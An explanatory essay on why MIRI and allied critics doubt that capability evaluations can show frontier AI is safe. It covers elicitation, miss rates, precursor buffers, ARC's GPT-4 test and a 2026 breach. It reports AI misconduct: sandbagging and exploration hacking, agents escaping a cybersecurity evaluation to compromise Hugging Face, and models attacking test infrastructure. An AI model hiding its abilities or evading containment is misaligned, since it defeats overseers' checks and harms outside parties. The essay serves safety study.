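# Why MIRI and Allied Critics Say Capability Evaluations Cannot Make AI Safe

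## What capability evaluations are and how companies use them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The evaluations at issue here test for abilities that could cause great harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run them on their most advanced ("frontier") models and use the results to decide whether to keep developing a model, whether to release it and what safeguards to add.

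Developers need such tests because they do not program a model's abilities directly. They train a large network on data, and nobody knows for certain which abilities it has gained until someone tries it out. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting the next model's abilities a "fun guessing game". Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff are among the sharpest critics of relying on these tests.

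### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation begins with a threat, meaning a way a model might contribute to a disaster. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early list of the abilities such threats would require, including cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", the ability to break out of a computer system and keep copies running elsewhere. The paper used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

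Nobody can safely test for harm of that size directly, so evaluators choose other tasks to stand in for it. To test for manipulation, for example, Google DeepMind built a game in which the model must get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a chosen word. Other studies measure "uplift", which is how much a model helps people with a harmful task.

Evaluators next use prompting, tools and extra training to try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They may let the model run code, give it more computing time per problem, or test a version that has had no safety training and so does not refuse. Then they score the attempts and compare the result with a threshold set beforehand.

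OpenAI's tests of its model Astra for cyberattack capability in the summer of 2026 show the whole sequence. OpenAI's top threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that can, unaided, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also applies to a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks built on known software flaws. Because known flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, the evaluators also assembled 20 severe flaws that had been discovered more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke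 out of the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the underlying machine, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

That last step took judgement, because the threshold is described in words and no score on 20 browser flaws can show by itself whether a model meets the description "many well-protected systems". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

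Test scores matter little for one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns the automation of AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, then *effective compute*, which counts both, grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, two such years of progress fit into one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. A company has to track its own progress to know whether such a doubling has happened or is about to.

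### The rule built on the tests

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rule linking test results to safeguards or pauses. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. These policies let companies proceed by default. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the model reaches none of the thresholds, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities required to cause severe harm.

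If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, from theft, and others limit what users can get the model to do. Companies differ on when safeguards must be in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards against harmful use before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For thresholds that concern harmful use by people, Google requires limits on use only before outside release, so internal use and further development can go on without them.

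OpenAI applied its rule to Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it confirmed the level, reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This is fair evidence that evaluations can change what a company does. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, which is more cautious than waiting for proof. The case also shows how short a stop can be, since the release came less than four weeks after the warning, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

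Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, find two premises beneath this way of working. They look at safety cases, structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and observe that these often assume:

1. If a model does not show an ability in tests, it is unlikely to do harm with that ability.
2. Before a model acquires a dangerous ability, evaluators will see a weaker one that gives warning of it.

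Google's default rule nearly restates the first premise. The second is needed because companies test at intervals while their models keep improving, so the result of a passed test has to cover both the current model and everything the company builds before the next test. Evaluators therefore look for precursor capabilities. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can write complicated ones with a hidden back door. The company keeps scaling up from one test to the next until the precursor appears, at which point it should still have time to prepare. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels for this purpose and calls the margin between them a safety buffer. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also move the threshold if a model reaches it but Google judges that the critical level is still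 distant.

These policies are now common among large developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, first proposed such policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the companies stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

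Several policies have changed since that count. Google's reached version 3.1 in April 2026 and Anthropic's reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's main framework dates from April 2025, but the company added a second document in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the main framework. Meta and xAI have also published fuller versions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still judged that the big developers' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

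Anthropic made the policy change that matters most for the argument over evaluations. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations alone. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still makes a narrower promise to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past its research-automation threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development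 includes a pledge that Anthropic has since made conditional on its competitors' progress.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A dangerous ability can lead to harm in two ways. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do harm, as when a criminal has it write an attack on a hospital's network. Misalignment risk is the risk that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's preparations for Astra covered both, and the company noted that misaligned models can be dangerous during internal development as well as after release. Withholding a model from the public keeps it from criminals, provided nobody steals the weights, but does not protect against what the model itself does inside the company.

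Evaluators also need to meet a different standard for misuse than for misalignment. To assess misuse, they have to be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do, and they can gain an advantage by keeping the unrestricted version in-house. With misalignment, the model itself uses the abilities, and it may be able to do things that no evaluator has thought to try.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing both a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. They called the propensity tests "alignment evaluations". OpenAI ran one on Astra after an incident in which its AI agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators took the hardest tasks from that test and gave the model an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving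 the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs. Astra, the more capable hacker, never did in these tests.

It is hard to know how far such a result applies outside the test. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build, because a model must behave well across a huge range of situations. A model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. They therefore suggested, as a cautious rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned.

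Companies rely heavily on capability tests because propensity is hard to measure. If a model cannot carry out an attack, a company does not need to know whether it would. Anthropic expects that a developer's first argument for ruling out sabotage by its own models can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the models cannot do. That argument no longer holds once a model gains the ability. OpenAI lost the argument for cyberattacks with Astra, and now relies on training the model to behave, blocking misuse and monitoring.

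### The evaluators' claim and the critics' starting point

The people who build evaluations do not generally claim that passing them proves a model safe. Shevlane and 20 co-authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, called evaluation "necessary" but "*not sufficient*" for dealing with extreme risks. They listed several weaknesses. Models can have abilities that nobody has noticed. For example, GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks. A model that detects it is being tested might behave well for that reason alone. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, and too much faith in good results could lead a company to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) was similarly guarded, describing full safety cases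 as an aspiration and acknowledging how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The critics and the evaluators agree about many of the tests' flaws, but they disagree about whether it is reasonable to keep building more capable models while relying on those tests. The best-known critics are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, for which Barnett and Thiergart wrote, develops the argument in terms regulators use.

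Sympathetic outsiders who make related points include John Wentworth, an independent researcher in alignment theory, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who follows the companies' policies closely. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI treating persuasion by AI as a matter for society at large and insisted that a company must track risks long before they become problems.

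MIRI's position rests on a belief about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably want what its makers intend. Engineers usually learn from accidents, as they did with bridges and rockets, but a misaligned superintelligence could leave no survivors to learn from the failure. The methods for aligning it would therefore have to work the first time such a failure is possible. For someone who believes this, an evaluation that detects a dangerous capability is of limited use when nobody knows how to make the system safe, which is why MIRI asks governments to halt the work.

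Most of the companies building these systems reject the premise, or at least act as if steady work will solve alignment. OpenAI can cite Astra's behaviour in its tests as an example of such progress. But Barnett and Thiergart's objections concern what a test result can establish, so even a reader who is hopeful about alignment has to answer them.

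## Why a passed test does not show that a model is safe

In their two papers of late 2024, Barnett and Thiergart see some value in the tests. When a model completes a task, evaluators know for certain that it can do at least that much. This is a lower bound on the model's abilities, and a company's safeguards must at least cover it.

Evaluators can learn little from a lower bound about tasks unlike those in the test. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, it will probably correctly answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But attackers do not pick their targets from that set, and the model may do much better on real systems by taking approaches that nobody tried in the test.

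Barnett and Thiergart also grant that tests could in principle rule out misuse, provided the evaluators outdo every attacker. That is realistic against amateurs, but much less so against a hostile government, whose specialists' skill is secret and therefore hard for outsiders to estimate. If someone steals the weights, or the company publishes them, attackers can work on the model as freely as the evaluators can. Skilled attackers have little reason to use weak models, but that changes once a model can do something they cannot, or can do their work cheaply and in bulk. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current tests overlook important threats or draw out too little of what models can do.

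### Why a failed attempt sets no upper bound

To establish an upper bound on what a model could do, evaluators would have to know that no other prompt, tool or round of training would have got a better result, and they have no method for finding that out.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is about hacking. In April 2024 Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests that included buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a block of memory than it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 5% on the buffer overflow tests. Meta's testers concluded that language models had "a ways to go" on the benchmark and that current models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

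Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, tried the same tasks with a different setup. The original test had given the model a program's source code and required the attack string immediately, without any reasoning first. Glazunov and Brand let the model write out its reasoning, gave it a code browser, a debugger and a place to run Python, and allowed it up to 16 steps. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten. Repeated attempts alone would not have achieved this, since 20 attempts with the original prompt raised the score only to 20%, all of it from partial solutions. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to find a flaw and exploit it, raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lighter Google model, from 26% to 72% over 20 attempts.

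The example shows that the score was badly wrong, but not that anyone overlooked a danger. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed to improve substantially before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Every exercise was certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of the work on real software is deciding where to look for one.

Test scores still depend on the testers' methods, although testers have learned a good deal since 2024. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on six models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The models received much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and could submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from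 the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, with wide variation. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, was also about 12 points, but it fell to about 8 when the model wasn't told whether each answer was right. On two software-engineering benchmarks, where testers already use large budgets, the gains were below 1.5 points.

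The hacking results bear most directly on safety. The institute tested ten models on 71 exercises in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even tests this long did not show the most the models could do. Newer models generally scored higher at large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate each new generation by more.

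Extra effort to improve a model's performance does not always help much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to make gpt-oss, a model with public weights, as good at hacking as they could. Besides reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, they tried further training on examples and several ways of choosing the best of many attempts. None of these additional methods improved performance by more than four percentage points. The researchers found this unsurprising because the model already had extensive training in carrying out long tasks with tools.

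In July 2024, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that before GPT-4's release, METR had forecast how often the public would get the model to do things the testers had thought impossible. She said the actual number was at the low end of the forecast, which is some reassurance that competent testers do not usually miss by as much as Meta did. Barnes still conceded the critics' point: "We don't have good evidence of upper bounds." She said she would feel more reassured if the model could not learn some skill that a dangerous task clearly requires, even when trained directly on examples of it. In most cases, she added, a model that gets enough examples does about as well as people.

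### What a pass is worth

A pass can be good evidence without being proof. How good depends on the miss rate, the chance that a model with the dangerous ability will pass anyway. If *p* is the chance before the test that the model has the ability, and *m* is the miss rate, then after a pass the chance is

*p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*),

assuming that the test never finds the ability in a model that lacks it.

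Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have it and 800 would not. A test that misses the ability half the time passes 100 of the dangerous models along with all 800 harmless ones, so a model that passes still has a 100 in 900 chance of being dangerous, or about 11%. If the test misses the ability only 5% of the time, it passes 10 dangerous models, and the chance falls to 10 in 810, or about 1%.

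A company with the better test learns a lot from a pass. The critics and the evaluators therefore disagree about whether anyone can know the miss rate. Suppose the evaluators believe it is 5% but admit a 10% chance that their whole approach fails on this model, in which case the model would pass regardless of its capabilities. The miss rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%, and a pass leaves a 3.5% chance that the model is dangerous, nearly three times the chance with a 5% miss rate. A second test of the same kind helps little. Two passes would leave a chance below 0.1% if each test independently missed 5% of the time, but they leave about 2.5% if both tests share the 10% chance of failing completely.

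Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compares one model with a safer one that misbehaves half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, then 520 prompts without a harmful answer raise the odds that the model is the safer one by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result therefore provides almost no evidence about rare failures, which is a problem if even one could be catastrophic.

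Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt raises the odds that a model is safe ninefold. If an attack works on 90% of both, its failure is no evidence of safety. Kaur's calculations assume that the attempts are roughly independent, and she notes that this assumption fails if a model recognises the test and follows one strategy throughout. Testers may then learn little more from thousands of prompts than from a few.

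### Why misalignment makes the miss rate harder to know

A misaligned model might use abilities that no human can draw out of it, so Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators would have to measure close to the upper limit of what it can do. The evaluators would also have no rival attackers to compare themselves with.

For instance, a model might have most of the skills for a dangerous task and learn the rest while working on it, from documents it reads or from its own mistakes. Language models can learn this way without any change to their weights. Testing each skill separately would not show whether the model could learn the missing ones during the task.

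Barnes offers a partial reply. She told Filan that an ability a model cannot reliably use is not very frightening unless a single use could do enormous harm. If clever testers cannot get a model to show an ability, the model may well be unable to call on it either. This is a fair point about models with a limited understanding of their own abilities, but it is less reassuring about a model that understands its abilities better than its testers do.

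Evaluators can also choose the wrong tasks. A stand-in task works only if any model capable of the real harm would also succeed at it. Experts can judge this for human attackers from how people carry out such attacks, but an AI might cause the same harm without the skill being tested. Evaluators may also overlook a threat entirely. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological dangers that no human expert had thought of. Evaluators would have no test for such a threat, so they would always miss it.

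Finally, a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might recognise a test of its hacking skills and deliberately fail, leading the company to set up weaker security than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbaggers by studying the models' answers, examining their internal workings or training them further, but could not do so reliably. Training models to underperform made the sandbagging artificial, but it also meant the researchers knew which models were sandbagging and could count the second team's mistakes.

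Outside reviewers have raised the same problem with a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that a model could not scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers, because it lacked basic awareness of its own situation and could not match the stealth of the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents counter-cases, which deliberately argue the other side. In one, the reviewers object that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, they add that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for very high-stakes decisions. A counter-case is one-sided by design, but the objection about independence matters for the arithmetic above,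 because several tests that can fail for the same reason provide little more evidence than one. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaving models are weakening.

### How far better testing can lower the miss rate

A good way to counter simple sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well. A model that was only pretending to be incompetent should then perform at its full ability. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance, while clever prompting did not. The training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score does not prove that a model was hiding anything. This matters little to a company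 that wants to know what its model can do, because it needs the higher score in either case.

Outside auditors can catch mistakes that a company's own staff overlook or would rather not find. Barnett and Thiergart favour such audits and want auditors to have everything the developer has, including the right to fine-tune the model and a version of it without safety training. They propose that the auditors test first, the company then runs its own tests, and the auditors review those tests and follow up. Such audits would lower the miss rate, but auditors would face the same limits as the company on what they can elicit from a model.

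Evaluators can also leave a safety margin. When METR tested GPT-4, it could not fine-tune the model, so its staff helped the model past obstacles that they expected developers to remove soon. For example, the model was bad at using web pages, so a person did the clicking and described each page to it. The model still failed, usually at the next obstacle. Barnes agreed that such a result gives a soft upper bound, because a model that fails even with help is probably some distance from succeeding alone. But it is hard to know how much help is enough. A margin of 10 percentage points would have covered the small gains that OpenAI found with gpt-oss, but it would have been far too narrow for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflows.

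Barnett and Thiergart reply that fine-tuning requires examples, and none exist for abilities beyond those of any human, such as a new type of software attack that no person has discovered. "We can't train on examples we don't have," they write. Barnes had already described this limit to Filan, along with a related one. A model might be unable to do a task the way humans do, and so learn nothing from human examples, yet be able to do it in another way that suits it better.

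This is the strongest part of their argument, but it does not apply equally to all abilities. Anyone can check whether an attack on a computer works, even if nobody has seen one like it before. Developers can therefore reward a model for success and let it find its own methods, without giving it examples. Tests can also reveal things humans didn't know, as when OpenAI's Astra found two unreported flaws during its evaluation. For abilities like these, the lack of examples is less of an obstacle than Barnett and Thiergart suggest. It is still a serious obstacle where success is hard or dangerous to check, as with a new pathogen or a plan to deceive a whole organisation.

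Reinforcement learning also works only if the model attempts the task. If it never does, it earns no reward, and the training has nothing to strengthen. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Barnes expected that models could already do it when told to. She worried about it more than about models resisting training on examples, which she thought would be very difficult for them. Better testing can greatly reduce the miss rate for abilities that people understand and can check, but nobody has shown how to measure the remaining miss rate for a capable model that works against its testers.

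### The rule in *Declare and Justify*

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make companies defend the reasoning behind their tests. For an existing model, they say a pass depends on three assumptions: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, the stand-in tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and the elicitation was adequate. They add seven more for predictions about future models, including that a weaker ability will appear first and give warning. They think companies might be able to justify the first three for misuse, with enough work and expertise, but they know of no way to justify them for models acting on their own.

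Barnett and Thiergart propose a rule for companies that use test results to argue that a system is safe. The company must publish its assumptions and its reasons for believing them, leaving out anything that would help attackers, and independent experts then review them. Development must stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger, if the company does not list its assumptions, or if the experts find its reasons inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions must hold "with very high probability". A company may still run tests whose assumptions it cannot justify, but it may not use those tests to argue that a system is safe.

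This reverses the default in the companies' own policies, which let work continue unless a test finds a problem. A company that claimed the 1% risk in the illustration would have to justify its belief that its test misses only 5% of dangerous models and its confidence that the model was not sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet do this for misalignment, so a regulator who agreed would have to stop work on any high-risk system whose safety case depends on what the model cannot do.

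A company could base its case on something else, as OpenAI did when it cited Astra's good behaviour, along with blocking and monitoring. Barnett and Thiergart see much the same gap in evidence about behaviour. A "honeypot", a situation in which the model could do harm and seemingly get away with it, can expose a misaligned model, but a model that behaves well in one may only have detected the test. Blocking and monitoring, however, are meant to work even if the model is misaligned, and an objection to capability tests does not by itself show that they fail.

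Regulators would also find it hard to set a threshold for the rule, because Barnett and Thiergart put no number on "very high probability". In the illustration, a 10% doubt about the method nearly tripled the remaining risk, so 90% confidence in the assumptions would be far too little for a system that could cause a catastrophe. But if regulators demanded near-certainty, even a careful company with an excellent test might never satisfy them.

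## Why a failed test may come too late

A model fails a capability evaluation when it shows a dangerous ability or a precursor to one. Critics and evaluators both trust such a result, but they disagree about whether it will come early enough for a company to prepare before the danger arrives.

### How much warning a precursor gives

Suppose a company tests its models each time effective compute has grown by a factor of *k*, and a dangerous ability takes *g* times as much effective compute to appear as its precursor. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test, and the company scales up by almost a factor of *k* before it tests again. The tests are therefore sure to detect the precursor before the dangerous ability appears only if *g* is at least *k*.

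Suppose the company tests at levels 1, 4 and 16, so *k* is 4, and the precursor appears at 1.2. If *g* is 6, the danger appears at 1.2 × 6 = 7.2, so the test at 4 gives warning. If *g* is 3, the danger appears at 3.6, so the model is already dangerous when the company tests it at 4.

When *g* is smaller than *k*, the company gets a warning in time only if the precursor happens to appear shortly enough before a test. If the precursor is equally likely to appear anywhere between two tests, counting each doubling of effective compute as the same distance, the chance that a test detects it before the dangerous capability appears is log *g* / log *k*. With tests at every fourfold increase, that chance is 79% if *g* is 3, 50% if it is 2 and 13% if it is 1.2.

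The company also needs time to build safeguards. When *g* is 6 in the example, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 1.8 to get from the alarm at 4 to the danger at 7.2. This takes a little over three months at the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example of a normal year, and about seven weeks at double the pace. In six months, effective compute grows threefold at the normal pace and ninefold at double the pace, so to be sure of six months' preparation the company would need a *g* of at least 4 × 3 = 12 in the first case and 4 × 9 = 36 in the second.

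A company that stops scaling as soon as a model fails a test doesn't need this extra margin. This is one practical reason promises to pause matter, including the one Anthropic made conditional on its competitors' progress.

Testing more often also helps, since it lowers *k*, but no testing schedule can widen the gap between the precursor and the danger. If evaluators fail to draw out the precursor at one test, they have to wait for the next. To guarantee a warning despite one such miss, *g* would have to be at least *k*², which is 16 here.

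### Why the gap is hard to know in advance

Nobody can measure *g* until both abilities have appeared, which is too late for the measurement to help with that danger. Barnett and Thiergart note that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, and Google's framework explicitly discussed a safety buffer, while OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's later policy relied on one implicitly. They consider the assumption that this buffer exists poorly supported. The gap may be smaller than the company expects, or there may be none, if a single cause produces both abilities at once.

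Better elicitation could cause a sudden jump in a model's test scores. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow exercises rose sharply without any new training. If a company had treated occasional success on those exercises as the precursor and regular success as the danger, one change of method would have taken the model past both. A company that tracked only computing power would have seen no increase.

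The gap between a precursor and a dangerous capability can also be small when the precursor is easy to see. If an attack takes 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real attackers can retry a failed step, but a modest improvement on each step can turn a rare success into a common one. Evaluators who track the steps would get a warning, but they would still have to guess how soon models will be able to complete the full attack reliably.

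Past trends give some guidance, but they can underpredict progress, as they did for hacking. The research group Epoch AI combines several tests into an index of how well models can break into realistic systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol score far above the earlier trend on that index. A company that had used the trend to set its buffer would have had less time than it planned for.

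A failed test that comes too late is most serious if the model is misaligned, because the model can then be dangerous even if the company never releases it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such a model might get past the company's security during training or internal use and copy its weights to a server that nobody monitors. They also expect testing to fall further behind if AI systems take over AI research and humans no longer follow the work closely enough to know what to test for. In their view, an evaluation can mark the last moment at which a company must act, so the company should start before then.

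### The test of GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI published the results of an early attempt to test for this kind of danger before a release. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, had examined whether GPT-4 could survive and spread if it ran without supervision. To do so, it would need to get money, rent servers, copy itself onto them and avoid shutdown.

The testers told the model it was running on a cloud server and gave it a goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. It could write out its reasoning, run code, use a browser and hand tasks to fresh copies of itself. They first asked it for plans and judged whether these could work, then tested it on the individual tasks, such as using the money in a cryptocurrency wallet to rent and set up a server.

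A researcher supervised every step, ran the model's commands and gave it the results. The team used stand-ins for the riskier tasks. For example, the targets of a phishing email, a message meant to trick someone into giving up a password, were ARC staff or people who had agreed to take part. The model also dealt with some people who did not know about the test, including a worker hired through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, but a researcher passed on its messages and could take over.

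ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This was weak evidence about the product that OpenAI then released, because ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version. OpenAI had, in effect, kept scaling after the last test, and the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements bore on some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier version.

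Readers on AI safety forums quickly objected. Some thought the testers had given the model a chance to escape to see whether it would take it, a method that would go badly with a more capable model. Others asked what ARC would have done if the model had succeeded. John Wentworth argued that the alarm has to come before a model has the full capability. In the terms above, a test that sounds the alarm only when a model can already replicate itself has a *g* of 1. ARC's staff helped the model when it got stuck, which partly met this objection because it showed them how close the model had come.

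A lower bar also carries a risk. Another reader pointed out that if evaluators raise the alarm several times over models that turn out to be harmless, people may ignore them when the danger is real. Zvi Mowshowitz viewed the GPT-4 test more favorably, as a rehearsal.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, defended the test on similar grounds. He agreed that such evaluations did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and thought the lack of fine-tuning might be the most important omission. He thought they were useful for now because they helped build the institutions and methods that companies would need later. By then, he hoped, thorough tests would inform decisions about release and even about training.

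He replied to the charge of recklessness by saying that the evaluation was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the release of GPT-4, let alone the training of GPT-5. He thought that underestimating a model and walking into danger was a much larger risk than causing an accident during a test. He added that evaluators would need to take more care as they began using riskier methods, such as fine-tuning, and as models improved.

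This seems right for GPT-4. The model was weak, a person carried out each of its commands, and millions of people were about to use a stronger version with far less supervision. But the comparison depends on the model's capability and the level of supervision, and both had changed by 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to late May, when an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet in ways the company had not allowed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

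On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff fixed what they had found and resumed the evaluations, but the people leading the response did not understand what the earlier signs meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring led it to the agents on 19 July. It connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day and announced its responsibility on 21 July. The break-in came about six weeks after the first signs, and OpenAI took about another week to notice what its models had done.

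The danger came from the evaluation itself. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it ran the test without its usual safeguards to estimate the most its models could do. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation more than a hundredfold. Although Christiano could reasonably assume the opposite in 2023, a model was therefore far more dangerous per task under test than in the product, at least for this kind of accident.

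The better elicitation that critics such as Barnett and Thiergart want can make testing more dangerous. Evaluators learn more about what a model can do when they remove its safeguards and give it more tools, but these are also the conditions in which it is most likely to do harm. Strict isolation and constant monitoring would reduce the danger, but OpenAI had neither.

The incident fits less well with the claim that dangerous abilities arrive without warning, because evaluators had already seen the ability and at least one sign of the behaviour. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that nobody should have been surprised by what the models could do. Several independent tests had shown that leading models could find unknown flaws and use them against realistic systems. The UK AI Security Institute had found that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated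 corporate network. It had also seen a model try to get into the evaluation system itself when given a hacking exercise that was accidentally impossible.

According to *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* (Mowshowitz, 2026), people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had received warnings about its training approach after earlier tests. OpenAI did not act on those warnings in time. A company can correct that kind of failure, but it cannot act on a warning that leaves no time before the harm.

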